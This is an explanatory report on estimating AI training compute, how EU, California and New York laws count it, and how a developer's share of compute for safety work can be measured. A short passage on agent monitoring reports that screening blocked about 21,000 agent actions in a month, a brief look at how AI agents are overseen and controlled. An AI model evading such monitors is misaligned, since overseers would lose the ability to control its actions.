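The hardware method with 31% utilisation comes within about 4% of the short formula. The gap remains because 6 million GPU-hours, at 723 tokens per second per GPU, would be enough to process 15.6 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion in the training data. The chips may have been slower at some stages, or the developers may have rounded up the hours.

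This agreement mainly tests whether the figures for chips, hours and tokens are consistent with each other. The 31% comes from multiplying the measured speed in tokens by the same six operations per parameter as in the architecture method, so if six were the wrong number for Apertus, both results would be wrong by the same proportion. Counters in the chips that record the arithmetic they perform would provide a more independent check, but they would also include repeated calculations.

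The 50% in the table is the utilisation the Commission assumes in its own examples. Applying this figure to Apertus gives a result about 60% higher than the detailed count, which puts the model above the EU's threshold instead of well below it.

In a more extreme case from its list of examples, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100 hours at 50% utilisation. The architecture method would give the same figure only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. Either the utilisation was far below 50%, or the hours included other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

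The last row of the table uses a different measure of time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. That is nearly 50% more than the 6 million for the main run, a figure that excludes time lost to failures, downtime and early performance problems. A calculation that uses the longer time has to lower the utilisation to about 20%, because otherwise it would count idle hours as training.

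### Which method to prefer

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any training technique and lets developers keep a model's design secret. But it can't separate activities that run on the same chips. If a rule counts training but not data generation done on shared chips, the developer needs the architecture method to divide the total.

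In their more detailed guidance, they suggest using both methods and taking the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is. For the Apertus estimates of 6.3 and 10.7 × 10²⁴, the harmonic mean is 7.9 × 10²⁴ and the ordinary average is 8.5 × 10²⁴. Averaging makes sense if both estimates contain errors of about the same size, but here the higher estimate rests on a utilisation that the measured speed contradicts, so it would be better to find and correct the mistake.

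The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, reports that this study and other work by its outside experts informed the guidelines. But the Commission did not adopt the harmonic mean. It lets developers use either method, or any other they judge accurate enough, as long as they document their assumptions.

### Number formats, sparsity and repeated calculations

Chips can work faster if they store each number less precisely. Most published training runs have used 16 bits for each number, but some developers now use 8. Erben and colleagues note that switching from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The number of operations stays the same, and both they and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. They do this because models trained with the same number of operations have similar capabilities in either format. But the cost can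 differ a lot, so a FLOP total is a poor guide to spending unless the reader also knows the format.

The hardware method needs peak speed and utilisation figures for the same number format. The Apertus team tried 8-bit numbers while training a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version. The peak speed doubled, but each chip processed only 26% more tokens per second (8,790, up from 6,960). An estimator who doubled the peak but kept the old utilisation would have overstated the computation by about 58%. When a developer mixes formats and can't separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak of the least precise one. They accept that this may overstate the total, because they consider that the safer mistake for a regulator.

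The experiment also included some discarded training, which chip time includes but the architecture method leaves out. After the model had trained on about 300 billion tokens with 8-bit numbers, its errors increased sharply, so the team went back to an earlier copy and to 16-bit numbers. The discarded training amounted to about 2% of the 15 trillion tokens.

Chipmakers also publish higher peaks for sparse calculations, in which half of the parameters in each small group are zero and the chip can skip them. For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP per second with this feature, twice the 989 × 10¹² without it. Applying the higher figure to an ordinary model such as Apertus would double the estimate. If a model uses this kind of sparsity, Erben and colleagues count only the operations on nonzero parameters.

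Repeated calculations cause a smaller difference. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter from six to eight, or by 33%. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude these repeated operations, so a developer who relies on the chips' own counters has to subtract them.

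### Why GPU-hours on different chips don't add up

A GPU-hour on a new chip can contain several times as much arithmetic as one on an old chip. These are the approximate peaks for three generations of Nvidia chips, using 16-bit numbers without sparsity:

| Chip | Peak speed (10¹² FLOP per second) | Most FLOP in an hour | H100 hours for the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.32 |
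| H100 | 989 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 |

EngGPT2 took about 250,000 hours on A100s, almost three times the roughly 88,000 hours that Thomson took on B200s. Converted at peak speed, however, EngGPT2 used the equivalent of 79,000 H100 hours and Thomson used 200,000, which makes Thomson the larger project. The original hours add up to 338,000, but that total measures neither computation nor cost. The converted hours add up to 279,000, which at least measures the capacity that the two projects used.

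A conversion rate based on peak speed is still approximate, and it depends on the number format. The A100 has no faster mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so an H100 hour is worth about three A100 hours in 16-bit training, but more than six if a developer compares the H100's 8-bit peak with the A100's 16-bit peak. The rate also assumes that both chips reach the same utilisation. If A100s reached 45% and B200s 30%, a B200 would do less than five times as much useful work per hour as an A100, although its peak speed is about seven times as high. Running the same training job on both chips and comparing their speeds gives a better rate, but only for similar jobs. Companies that report how they divide their computing among teams face the same problem if the teams use different chips.

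For a single run on a mixture of chips, the Commission allows an average peak speed weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the chips run for the same time at similar utilisation. Otherwise, it is safer to calculate the operations for each type of chip and add them up.

### What a 30% error does near a threshold

The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the report gives *R*, the actual total should lie between 0.7*R* and 1.3*R*. Near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, this has the following effect:

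| Reported total (FLOP) | What the actual total could be |
|---|---|
| Below 7.7 × 10²⁴ | Below the threshold |
| 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ | On either side of it |
| Above 1.43 × 10²⁵ | Above the threshold |

A developer could report 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that actually took 1.28 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. Two estimates for the same model could differ by a factor of 1.86 and both be acceptable, if one is at the bottom of the margin and the other at the top.

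A developer still has to report its own best estimate. If that estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵, it can't report 9.3 × 10²⁴ because the margin would cover the difference. The margin protects developers who make honest errors, particularly when they have to estimate the total before training finishes.

Developers can also get results on different sides of the threshold without making measurement errors. If a detailed count gave 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a larger model with the same proportions of attention and other work as Apertus, the short formula would give 9.8 × 10²⁴. The Commission accepts both methods, and the 7% difference is well within the margin, but only the detailed count exceeds the threshold.

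The two general methods often differ by more than that. Erben and colleagues found that they differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. A reported figure that is 1.4 times too high falls inside the margin, because the actual total is 29% below it, but one that is 1.4 times too low falls outside, because the actual total is 40% above it.

There is similar uncertainty at the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. *EngGPT2* classes its model as general-purpose. Training took 250,000 A100 hours, which allow at most 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model exceeds the threshold only if average utilisation was above 36%. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the margin of error would extend below the threshold.

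The training compute of the largest models grows fourfold each year, so a 30% error equals only about ten weeks of growth and matters mainly for models close to a threshold. A regulator could ask for a detailed count for those models, but it would have to rely on the developer's own records, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the US rules had established an independent technical check on reported totals.

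The type of chip and the number of hours are often the easiest facts for an outsider to confirm, but they may not be enough to show whether a model exceeded the EU's threshold. For Apertus, they show only that the total was below 2.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The number of parameters and training tokens shows that Apertus did not exceed it. If a developer keeps those numbers secret, outsiders may be unable to tell.

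## How laws define training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. These laws set different thresholds and also differ in which work they count, so a developer can correctly report one total to the European Commission and use a lower one to check whether California's law applies.

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train a model, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate some of the training data with a separate teacher model, which it never releases. Training the teacher took another 10²⁶ FLOP. The total is 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the company would probably not report that figure under either law.

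### The EU's cumulative total

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's copy of *Article 51*. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through the economy or society, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

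*Recital 111* in the Act's preamble explains what "cumulative" includes, which Article 51 does not. It covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (data produced by a model).

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The invented company's total is therefore 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, made up of pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them, so a developer that departs from them takes a risk.

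The recital and the guidelines differ on when counting stops. The recital refers to work before deployment, while under the guidelines, developers should monitor their compute throughout a model's life, including after release. Suppose a company releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, the total is now 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company has to notify the Commission. A lawyer could argue from the recital that the total is still 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, but it makes more practical sense because developers often keep improving models after release.

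The guidelines also use "training compute" for a narrower total. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only the computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Developers compare this total with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and exceeding it is one sign that a model is general-purpose. If a company used 8 × 10²² FLOP for training and 4 × 10²² for generating data, its narrower total would be 8 × 10²², below the threshold, while its cumulative total would be 1.2 × 10²³.

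In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from them. The narrow total may or may not include the generation, because the guidelines don't specify whether it contributes "directly" to the update. Generation can take several times as much computation as learning, so including it could put a small model above 10²³ FLOP.

The European Commission's consultation draft set that threshold ten times lower, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission explained that several of the models behind the draft figure came from academic or non-profit groups and were not typical of the models it meant to regulate. A model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP would have met the draft criterion but not the final one.

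### Generated data and discarded work

Developers have to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best. The invented company would count its full 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if it used only a tenth of the data.

But the guidelines exclude failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A failed experiment can be hard to distinguish from a large batch of rejected samples. If half of the invented company's generation went into a batch that its researchers threw away, the company could report a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by calling the batch rejected samples, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by calling it a failed experiment.

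Developers can leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because, according to the Commission, such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This is sensible for text that a company collects from the internet, but a company knows which data it generated itself. A company that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data could apparently fall below the 10²⁵ threshold by publishing the data. The guidelines don't specify whether it would have to publish before training starts.

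The guidelines also count the compute used to generate private training data with another company's model. For Microsoft's phi-4, they would therefore include the compute used to generate text with GPT-4o, which Erben and colleagues' rule leaves out. A developer in this position would have to estimate that compute without knowing the size of the other company's model.

The Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, which could cause a further problem. Developers often run models with integers, which take fewer resources to process, and could generate training data this way. A literal reading of the threshold would exclude those operations. The Commission would have good reason to reject that reading, since data generated with integers improves the model just as much, but the guidelines don't address the issue.

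The other exclusions mostly follow from the principle that only work that improves the model should count. Besides repeated calculations, developers can leave out tests of the finished model. They can also leave out research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, which covers most experiments. The EU's total is therefore close to the Frontier Model Forum's narrow measure plus data generation.

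The exclusion of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, is harder to apply. Developers don't have to count the computation used to train a reward model, but the guidelines don't exclude the computation used to run it. That computation probably counts under the general rule, because it helps to improve the main model.

### Teachers, copies and merged models

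The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. The hypothetical company therefore leaves out the 10²⁶ FLOP it used to train the parent model, but counts the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that model used to generate data. Including the parent model's training would raise the total from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer that merges models or starts training from existing parameters has to include the computation that produced those parameters in its total. For example, merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold even though neither original model was.

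A developer can combine distillation with reused parameters, for example by removing parts of a large model and then training what remains on the large model's outputs. The developer may leave out the large model's training compute under the rule on distillation, because the large model is a parent, but must include it under the rule on reused parameters. The guidelines don't specify which rule takes priority. The rule on parameters seems the better fit, because the small model contains part of the large one.

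The rules also leave some doubt about whether a distilled model counts as a separate model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary on Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger versions they are based on met the test.

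Suppose the invented company uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil its finished model into a small one. On the law firm's approach, the small model would be a version of the large one, and the company could have the same duties for it. If it is a separate model, the company would count about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Treating it as a version is more natural if it is a compressed copy of the large model, while treating it as separate is more convincing if it starts from random parameters and has its own large pre-training run.

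The teacher may need its own notification, even though it adds nothing to the student's total. The teacher took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the company never released it, and the Act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market. However, the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Generating training data for a commercial model might qualify, in which case the company would have to report both the student, at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the teacher, at 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

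### When another company modifies a model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant. The guidelines' numerical test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the invented model.

A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original took uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. A company that modified the invented model with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore be a provider if it couldn't find out or estimate the original's training compute, but not if it could, because the cut-off is 13 times lower without that figure.

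Thomson, which Thomson Reuters adapted from an open model using about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, shows how much can depend on this. If the company offered it in the EU, the test would give these results:

| What the company knows about the original model | Cut-off (FLOP) | Is it a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ | No |
| Training compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Yes |
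| Training compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, so a modifier can usually make a rough estimate of the original model's training compute. This is harder for companies that adapt closed models. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third of the original compute, and it said the test was mainly for the future.

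The test can also leave a model above the EU's threshold with nobody responsible for notifying the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.05 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold, but the first company's model is below it and the second company used less than a third of the original amount. The Commission could still act, since the test is only an indication and the Act lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

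The guidelines also don't specify whether to add up the compute used for a series of smaller changes. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", but a company might modify a model twice, using 20% of the original compute each time and 40% in total.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

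### Who receives the number in the EU

The EU's rules use a training-compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties, and they also require developers above it to report their figure to the authorities. A developer has to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The notification should describe how the developer made the estimate and give the total to two significant figures, so the invented company would report 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

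If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the compute it uses and plans to use. A developer that doubles its reinforcement learning halfway through a project may have to notify the Commission long after training started.

Because the 30% margin applies to this estimate, the invented company's actual total could be anywhere from 9.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Every figure in that range is far above the EU's threshold, but the lowest are below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A notification to the Commission may therefore be too imprecise to show whether a model falls under California's law, even if both laws counted the same work.

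Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can challenge. The developer can argue, for instance with test results, that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than as evidence that the model lacks it. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

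Developers of general-purpose models also have to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. The Act lists what this documentation should contain, including the training time and the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's requirements, provides a Model Documentation Form with fields for both.

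This documentation requirement covers more models than the notification requirement, including models well below 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers of openly released models can be exempt if they don't charge for them and the models pose no systemic risk. The public knows the training compute of Apertus, an open model below the threshold, because its developers chose to publish it.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish its training compute. The Commission must keep confidential any information it obtains through supervision that contains trade secrets. The Act does provide for a public list of models with systemic risk, so an outsider could learn that the invented model was on the list, but not whether its training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 1.3 × 10²⁶.

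The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the original timetable for the general-purpose model rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The 10²⁵ threshold did not change. The EU also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a formal implementing act, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

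The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

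A developer that fails to notify the Commission can be fined for that alone. It would be harder to penalise a developer that notified but left out, say, the compute used to generate a rejected batch of synthetic data, because the developer could cite the exclusion for failed experiments.

### California's count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, which avoids the EU's problem with number formats.

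The invented model exceeds California's threshold only because the law counts reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Pre-training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and reinforcement learning added 3 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. The company could argue that generating data is not part of a training run or a modification. A regulator could reply that the company used this computing to train the model, since the data had no other purpose. The company's argument is closer to the wording, which lists stages of training. The teacher's training is even further from that list, because the teacher is a separate model. The two laws therefore treat the same work as follows:

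| Work | 10²⁵ operations | EU cumulative total | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | Count | Count |
| Generating data | 2 | Count if the data is private | Unclear, probably leave out |
| Training the teacher | 10 | Leave out | Unclear, probably leave out |
| **Most likely total** | | **13** | **11** |

Training the teacher model took exactly 10²⁶ operations. California's law applies only above that number, so it would not cover the teacher. In practice, nobody can measure training compute precisely enough to rely on that conclusion.

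The same uncertainty affects the student, whose total is only 10% above the threshold. If the two estimation methods differed by their average factor of 1.4, a company using the lower result could get about 7.9 × 10²⁵ operations and conclude that the law didn't apply. California's definition has no equivalent of the EU's 30% margin and doesn't require a particular estimation method.

The law also differs from the EU's rules in how it treats companies that adapt other people's models. A model's total includes the original training as well as the modifications, so a lightly adapted version of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model using, or intending to use, that much computing. A company that added 10²⁴ operations to the invented model therefore does not seem to be a frontier developer, and California has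 no equivalent of the EU's one-third test for when a modifier takes on the duties.

A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers don't, but they still have to publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents. A fast-growing company could therefore earn billions of dollars in a year and still have the lighter duties until the next one.

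California's legislators knew these limits would leave some risks uncovered. They acknowledged in the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may need further laws. Unlike California, the EU does not use revenue to decide who has duties, though it does use turnover to set the maximum fine.

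The California Legislature's analysis describes three kinds of disclosure: safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers don't have to state in any of them how many operations they used to train a model. A report published under the law suggests that the model exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but does not show by how much. Even that inference is uncertain, because developers can also publish such reports voluntarily.

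### New York's tests of cost and distillation

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum computing cost of $100 million, based on market prices for cloud computing. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% utilisation, pre-training the invented model would cost about $112 million. At $1.50 an hour, it would cost about $84 million. Adding reinforcement learning would raise these costs to $154 million and $116 million.

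Under a cost test, whether a law applies depends on chip prices as well as the amount of computation. Two companies could train identical models a year apart and have different legal duties because chip rental prices had fallen. But as computing becomes cheaper, a law with a cost test continues to cover only expensive projects, without legislators having to raise the threshold.

Under the 2025 bill, a model distilled from a frontier model could also count as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, even if it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This cost threshold avoids the need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. If the invented company's teacher had taken slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a student that cost $10 million to train would have been covered. Under the EU's method, the same student's total would include the compute the teacher used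 to generate data for it, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The changes replaced the computing-cost threshold with an annual revenue threshold of $500 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The duties that follow

The invented company would have duties under both the EU's rules and California's, but only the EU would require it to report a number:

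| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely total (FLOP or operations) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Must the company report its total? | Yes, to the Commission | No |
| Must it publish its total? | No | No |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | Publish information about the model, report critical incidents and, if revenue exceeds $500 million, publish a safety framework |
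| Effect of revenue | Sets the maximum fine | Adds duties for large developers |

For the invented model, the unclear items don't change which duties apply. Without data generation, its EU total would still be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times the threshold, and its California total is above that state's threshold whether or not data generation counts. The unclear items would matter if reinforcement learning had taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁵. The company would then report 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commission, but if data generation didn't count in California, the total there would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the state's law would not apply.

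A journalist who saw the figure reported to the Commission could reasonably suspect that the company was evading California's law. To check, they would need separate compute figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation. The Commission's guidelines require only the total and a description of the method, so even the regulator might have to ask for that breakdown.

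## What counts as safety work, and as a share of what

The EU and California use training compute as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. Neither jurisdiction measures how much a developer does to make the model safe, so people who want to know this often look for the share of the company's resources that goes to safety. That share depends on which work counts as safety, which total it is a share of, and how long a period it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published percentages that readers have understood in several incompatible ways.

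### Six kinds of work

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out why it gives the answers it does. Evaluations test, for example, whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network. In refusal training, a developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Training on human feedback is broader. People compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

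Misuse classifiers are separate, usually small models that check customers' requests and the main model's answers for signs of misuse. Monitoring does a similar job for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions. The billion or so checks that blocked nothing also used computing.

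A company could describe all of this as safety work, but not all of it would count under every rule. A purpose rule counts work that people do to reduce risk. A team rule counts whatever the safety teams do. An effect rule classifies work by what it does to the model, regardless of its aim or which team does it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the computing that companies spend on making models more capable. It uses an effect rule, under which work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.

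### Purpose

The purpose rule is closest to what most people mean by safety work. It clearly includes refusal training, misuse classifiers, agent monitoring and interpretability research meant to detect deception.

Evaluations are harder to classify. A hacking test can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it can also show developers which skills to train next or which of two versions to sell. If a company runs the test once and uses the result for both purposes, the purpose rule gives no way to divide the cost.

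Training on human feedback causes the most disagreement. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to get AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It then became a standard way to make chatbots useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A company could reasonably call the same training run alignment research or product development.

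Outsiders also can't observe a project's purpose, so they have to rely on descriptions written by the company's own staff. A company that believes it exists to make AI safe could sincerely count most of its research as safety work. The exemption that Casper and colleagues proposed for training compute is narrower, because it covers only work done solely to reduce risk to society. The exemption wouldn't cover training on human feedback or any evaluation that also guides training.

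### Team

The team rule is much easier to apply because companies already assign staff, budgets and chips to teams. An auditor could add up what the safety teams use without judging whether each project counts as safety work. Estimates of safety staff, such as the 373 people that Glass.ai counted at four companies, use a version of this rule.

Measuring safety work by team makes the result depend on how a company organises its staff. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and moved the team's work to other groups. A count based on that team's name would have fallen to zero, even if every researcher had continued the same experiments. A company could also raise its safety share by moving an existing group into the safety department.

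The rule both overcounts and undercounts safety work. It includes a safety researcher who spends a month fixing a commercial product, but leaves out an engineer on a product team who trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic objected to this kind of omission when it said Glass.ai's estimate was too low.

### Effect

An effect rule prevents a company from counting capabilities research as safety research by renaming it. Under this rule, training on human feedback doesn't count as safety research because it makes the model more useful. Refusal training usually counts because it makes the model do less, though training a model to stop refusing harmless requests probably wouldn't. Tests for dangerous capabilities count as long as the developers don't use the results to improve the model.

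However, effects can be indirect and hard to predict. One of the tasks used to test H3, a language model architecture from 2022, came from interpretability research into how models copy patterns. The earlier researchers could not have known this would happen. Monitoring can also speed up research indirectly, because a company that can catch dangerous actions automatically can let more agents work with fewer people watching them.

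Dean and Larsen's wording leaves some doubt about how strict they mean to be. They define capabilities compute as anything with "any positive capabilities effects", and an auditor who took that literally would count very little as safety work. But their definition of non-capabilities research allows minimal effects on capabilities. They accept that a crisp definition is difficult, and argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use the exempt compute to make large capability gains. They put misuse classifiers in a separate category outside research.

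Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows AI progress when a regulator limits the activities it covers, still works when companies reframe what they do, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three criteria, but they prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute to improve safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would largely ignore activities that use little compute. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the safety exemption if auditors found it too hard to apply.

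Their definition suits a regulator who wants to limit capabilities research but is less suitable for measuring how much a company does for safety. It excludes work that makes a model both safer and more useful, which may be some of the most valuable safety work. A developer that had to maximise its safety share under this rule would have a reason to avoid such work.

The rule can also overstate safety work, because research that doesn't improve capabilities isn't necessarily safety research. Westover and Sheffield's definition exempts narrow product development, which might include adapting a model to one customer's documents. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) treat "safety research" and "non-capabilities R&D" as the same category. A reader who did the same with a company's figures could count product work as safety work.

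### One company under each rule

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing in a year and uses 660 for research and 300 for serving customers, leaving 40 idle. Misuse classifiers run on customer traffic, so they count toward the 300. Everything else in the table counts toward the 660. Safety teams run the interpretability research, evaluations and classifiers, while product and security teams handle the rest.

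| Work | Units | Purpose rule | Team rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | Count | Count | Count |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 15 | Count | Count | Count |
| Refusal training | 5 | Count | Leave out | Count |
| Training on human feedback | 40 | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Misuse classifiers | 40 | Count | Count | Count |
| Monitoring of agents | 20 | Count | Leave out | Count |
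| **Total units** | **130** | **130** | **65** | **90** |
| **Share of all computing** | | **13%** | **6.5%** | **9%** |
| **Share of research, without classifiers** | | **13.6%** | **3.8%** | **7.6%** |

The company could report any share from 3.8% to 13.6% without changing what it does. If it moved the monitoring group into the safety department, the share of all computing counted under the team rule would rise from 6.5% to 8.5%. Reading "any positive capabilities effects" literally would remove interpretability and monitoring from the last column, lowering its share from 9% to 6%.

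Misuse classifiers and human feedback are the largest items on the list, but a share of research leaves out the classifiers because the company runs them while serving customers. This is consistent, since the 660 units don't include customer traffic either. Adding the classifiers to the safety total but still dividing by research alone would be a mistake, and under the purpose rule it would give almost 20%.

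### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic published a real share on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research the company's own models do, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose compute partly because it is one of the easiest AI research inputs to verify.

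The allocation figures come from one week, 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. Infobae's examples of safety work were alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

Anthropic described the figures as conservative because, when work advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capabilities. Its rule therefore seems less strict than Dean and Larsen's. An experiment that helped safety a great deal and capabilities slightly would apparently count as safety for Anthropic but as capabilities for Dean and Larsen. Their rule would give 6% or less for the same week's work. A generous rule based on purpose would probably give more, though nobody outside the company can tell how much more.

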